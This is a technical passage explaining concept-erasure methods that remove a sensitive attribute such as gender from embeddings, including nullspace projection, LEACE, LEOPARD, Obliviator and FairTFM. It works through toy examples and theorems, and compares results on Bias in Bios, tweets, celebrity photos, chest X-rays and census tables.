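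$$x \;\to\; x - \frac{w\,(w^\top x)}{w^\top w}$$

That classifier now gives everybody the same score. A new one can often still predict S using another direction, so the program repeats the two steps until new linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

Suppose two groups are the same size and each embedding has two numbers. The table shows the embeddings before and after three kinds of erasure:

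| People | Original | One nullspace projection | Deleting the mean difference | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, everyone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second group, half | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second group, half | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

A linear classifier fitted by least squares subtracts the second number from the first. The result is 0 for everyone in the first group and 2 for everyone in the second, so it identifies S perfectly. Deleting that direction leaves half of the second group at (2, 2), where another linear classifier can still identify them. A second projection would hide S, but it would also give everyone the same embedding.

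The groups' means in the original data are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so they differ only in the first number. Replacing that number with its overall average of 1 makes the means equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to word embeddings. One projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

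### Why equal means defeat a linear classifier

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that the groups have equal mean embeddings if and only if no linear classifier can predict S with lower average loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss such as log loss.

If both groups have the same mean embedding, a linear classifier that predicts group membership gives them the same average score, as with LFR's assignments. With a convex loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average never raises the average loss, so the classifier does no better than giving everybody that one score.

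Now suppose the means μ₀ and μ₁ differ. The best constant prediction gives everybody the probability p, the share of people with S = 1. At that point, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the classifier's weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - S)\,X\big] = p(1-p)(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$$

This is not zero, so moving the weights slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss below that of the constant prediction.

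The theorem covers losses and average scores, but not decisions made with a cut-off. In the table's last column, the groups have equal means, and logistic regression trained to predict S would give everyone a probability of 0.5. But a vendor could use a linear rule that accepts anyone whose second number is above 0.5, which would accept half of the second group and nobody in the first.

### The smallest change that equalises the means

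LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear transformation that makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. With two groups, its formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - d\,\frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}, \qquad d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The owner needs S to calculate d but not to transform a new person's embedding, because the same formula applies to everyone.

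In the example, d is (2, 0) and the formula turns (x₁, x₂) into (1 + x₂, x₂), replacing the first number with the best linear guess from the second. This keeps more of the original data than the simpler method of replacing the first number with an average. The mean squared change is 1 instead of 1.5.

The difference in dimensions deleted is larger in real models. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 grammatical categories from embeddings made by BERT, an early language model, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360, and linear classifiers could still predict the categories better than by guessing.

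LEACE does not protect against non-linear classifiers. In the example, the second number is 0 for everyone in the first group and never 0 for anyone in the second, so a small decision tree can still identify everyone's group.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The usual test is Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies from the web. The task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has, and the sensitive attribute S is gender. The main fairness measure is the true positive rate gap. For nurses, this is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. Researchers combine the gaps across occupations by taking their root mean square.

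With BERT embeddings, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at recovering gender to the level of guessing. Its effect on the occupation classifier was less clear:

| Occupation classifier | Accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier fitted again | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The second row presumably shows the original classifier applied to the new embeddings, since refitting it changed the result. A vendor who receives erased embeddings would train a new classifier, so the third row is the relevant one. In that row, the gap falls by only a fifth, even though a linear test detects no gender information.

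This doesn't contradict the theorem. When occupations are unevenly split between the sexes, equal average scores overall can require unequal averages within an occupation.

### Matching more than the means

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, extended the matching to whole distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, learns which r dimensions of the embedding to keep. It writes the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and minimises

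$$\text{MMD}^2(P X_0,\, P X_1) + \gamma\,\|U^\top U - I\|^2$$

The first term compares the two groups' projected embeddings using five kernel widths. The second keeps the columns of U nearly perpendicular and their lengths close to 1, which prevents the embeddings from all shrinking to the same point. A smaller r removes more information about S, but also more of the other information in the embeddings.

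The MMD penalty alone was poor at removing strong linear differences, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first. The table shows that version on Bias in Bios, with two earlier non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train neural networks to spread out the embeddings within each group. Neural networks made all the predictions. The last column is the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for women and for men, which is half the figure in the paper:

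| Embeddings | Gender recovery | Occupation accuracy | True positive rate gap | Distance between predicted occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 | 0.285 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.165 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.140 |
| LEOPARD, r = 250 | – | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| LEOPARD, r = 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| LEOPARD, r = 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.145 |
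| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% | – | – |

Erasure changed the predictions people received. With 250 dimensions, both gaps fell by about a third, and the classifier mostly stopped favouring women in occupations where women are the majority. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13. But accuracy also fell by ten points, which may account for some of the improvement.

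In the row for 50 dimensions, gender recovery is barely above guessing, but the predicted occupations for women and men are still 0.145 apart. Someone who saw only those predictions could guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 57%. The recovery score needs checking because it reports plain accuracy, which can hide such a difference.

LEOPARD did less well on tweets, where S was whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English. FaRM and KRaM both reduced recovery of S from 88.0% to 53.7% and left sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. LEOPARD with 15 dimensions had 57.2% recovery and 70.2% sentiment accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the projection, which can only keep or delete a whole direction. In the two-dimensional example, a projection applied after LEACE would have to delete the only information left.

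### Newer non-linear methods

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove S gradually, in rounds. In each round, a neural network first reduces the embeddings' dependence on S, measured with the kernel criterion HSIC, while keeping their dependence on the original embeddings and, if available, the task labels. The method then solves an eigenvalue problem to find features that carry the useful information but have no measured dependence on S, and passes them to the next round.

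On biographies and tweets, Obliviator reduced recovery of the sensitive attribute nearly to the level of guessing, while the best earlier methods stayed 8 to 14 points above that level. Erasure also reduced accuracy less on embeddings from more capable models. Using embeddings from a DeepSeek model and the occupation labels, Akbari and colleagues removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy. They conclude that the loss depends partly on how a model encodes gender and occupation, and is not necessarily a fact about the world.

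Zhao and Gordon's argument is consistent with this. It extends to 28 occupations: under perfect parity, the two sexes' error rates must sum to at least the distance between their true occupation distributions. If that distance is near the 0.285 in the original predictions, accuracy of roughly 87% is still possible. The bound therefore can't explain why a classifier that starts at 80% accuracy loses 25 points.

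It does help explain another of their results. When they changed the mix of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, erasure reduced accuracy more. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to biased estimates of dependence. But if happy and sad tweets are equally common, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% of the rest, so no classifier with perfect parity can be more than 70% accurate on that data.

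*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler design that resembles the Variational Fair Autoencoder without its random noise. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty on the dependence between the code and S, and doesn't use occupation labels.

On BERT embeddings, with gender recovery at about 56%, this method kept about 74% accuracy on occupations. Obliviator kept about 56% without labels and 61% with them. The advantage held for three other language models:

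| Embeddings | Gender recovery | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues also prove that if the decoder rebuilds every embedding perfectly and the code is independent of S, the code keeps as much information as any code independent of S can. The proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of S, so it does not cover Bias in Bios, where occupation is not independent of gender. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, and that removing too little can give owners a false sense of protection.

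Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could block every non-linear classifier without destroying the embedding, unless they knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain S in encrypted form, which no practical test would find. The newer results show only that S can become very hard to recover with the classifiers researchers have tried.

### Erasure in image embeddings

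He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to embeddings from four image models. Two of them, CLIP and SigLIP, learned from images paired with text. The data were celebrity photographs with 85 pairs of labels, one serving as the task and the other as S. Recovery is an AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random person with the attribute above a random person without it:

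| Classifier trained to recover S after LEACE | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The linear classifier did slightly better than guessing on new people because LEACE equalises the means of a sample, and the population's means differ a little. The neural network's result is much more serious. If a classifier has an AUC of A, some cut-off on its score gives a parity gap of at least

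$$1 - \sqrt{2 - 2A}$$

A value of 0.863 corresponds to a gap of 0.47. LEACE therefore gives an owner of CLIP embeddings almost no protection against a hostile vendor with a small neural network.

#### When erasure reverses a gap

He and colleagues also studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and S was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The embeddings came from a model trained on chest X-rays.

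The table compares LEACE with the researchers' own variant, which equalises the means separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without one. All figures are AUCs:

| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear, collapsed lung with a tube against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
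| Linear, collapsed lung without a tube against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Recovery of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Before erasure, the linear classifier was slightly better at detecting a collapsed lung in patients with a tube than in those without. After LEACE, it was much worse at detecting one in patients with a tube. This happens because LEACE makes the two groups' average scores equal. Suppose a collapsed lung raises the average score by 1 in both groups. Patients with a tube would then average 0.77 more than the others, because their rate of collapsed lung is 77 percentage points higher. To make the averages equal, the classifier must score patients with a tube 0.77 lower than other patients with the same diagnosis. On average, a patient with both a tube and a collapsed lung then scores only 0.23 above a patient with neither.

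LEACE's effect on outcomes also depended on the vendor's classifier. A linear classifier's diagnosis score revealed the tube with an AUC of 0.909 before LEACE and 0.569 after. A neural network's diagnosis score still revealed it with an AUC of 0.880 after LEACE, so the parity gap would be at least 0.51 at some cut-off.

The variant restored most of the linear classifier's performance, and within each diagnosis the tube was about as hard to recover as after LEACE. It restores performance by keeping the overall association between the tube and the diagnosis, so it suits an owner who wants equal treatment of patients with the same condition rather than parity. Results were similar with BiomedCLIP, a medical image-text model. The variant had no advantage on celebrity photographs where the task and S were only weakly related.

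He and colleagues also tested a method that estimates how much S shifts each number in an embedding and subtracts that shift. The subtraction made the tube easier for a neural network to recover within each diagnosis, raising the AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the untreated embeddings.

### Fair embeddings for a new table

All the methods so far fit a transformation to one dataset and one sensitive attribute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* trains a single network, FairTFM, that can produce embeddings for a table it has never seen. FairTFM builds on tabular foundation models, which use a set of labelled rows to predict the labels of new rows without further training.

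FairTFM learns from 300,000 synthetic tables of 150 rows each. For each table, the program does the following:

1. It picks one feature at random to serve as S, removes it from the other features and, if it is a continuous number, divides its values into groups.
2. It shows the network some rows with their labels and S, and other rows with both hidden.
3. One part of the network predicts the hidden labels, and another predicts the hidden values of S.
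4. A gradient reversal layer trains the shared part of the network to help the first prediction and spoil the second.

Because S changes from table to table, the network has to work out from the labelled rows which information reveals the current S. A bank could then supply its past records, mark gender as S and get embeddings for new applicants in one pass, without knowing their gender.

The researchers compared these embeddings with LFR, a linear correlation remover and the original features. They used ACSIncome data from Alabama, with gender, race and age as S, and trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each version. The graphs for gender and boosted trees show that FairTFM balanced accuracy and fairness better than LFR and was competitive with the original features. The other attributes and classifiers showed a similar trend. The researchers varied only the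 trade-off setting of LFR, so tuning its other settings might narrow the difference.

The correlation remover worked best with logistic regression and made boosted trees much less fair. Like the subtraction method that failed on X-rays, it removes each feature's linear relationship with S, but doing so may make S easier to find. Suppose men work 5.3 hours a week more than women on average, the groups are the same size, and everyone reports whole hours. The remover subtracts 2.65 from men's hours and adds 2.65 to women's, so 40 hours becomes 37.35 for a man and 42.65 for a woman. The average hours are now equal, but boosted trees can use the decimals to identify each person's gender.

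The evidence that FairTFM removes S while keeping useful information is weaker than it looks, because the two results come from different fairness settings. The low recovery of S reported earlier came from the strongest setting, but the researchers highlight a small drop in label prediction, from 0.834 with the original features to 0.805, that came from a much weaker one. They also define a fair code as one that is independent of S among people with the same label, but their adversary isn't given the hidden label, so the training promotes parity instead.

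Across 120 census tasks, FairTFM's weaker setting had an average parity gap of 0.077 and 72.9% accuracy. TabPFN-2.5, a leading tabular model with no fairness training, had a gap of 0.121 and 77.0% accuracy. Much of the accuracy difference probably comes from FairTFM's small network, since on ten of the tasks, a network of the same design without fairness training had almost the same accuracy as FairTFM but larger gaps.
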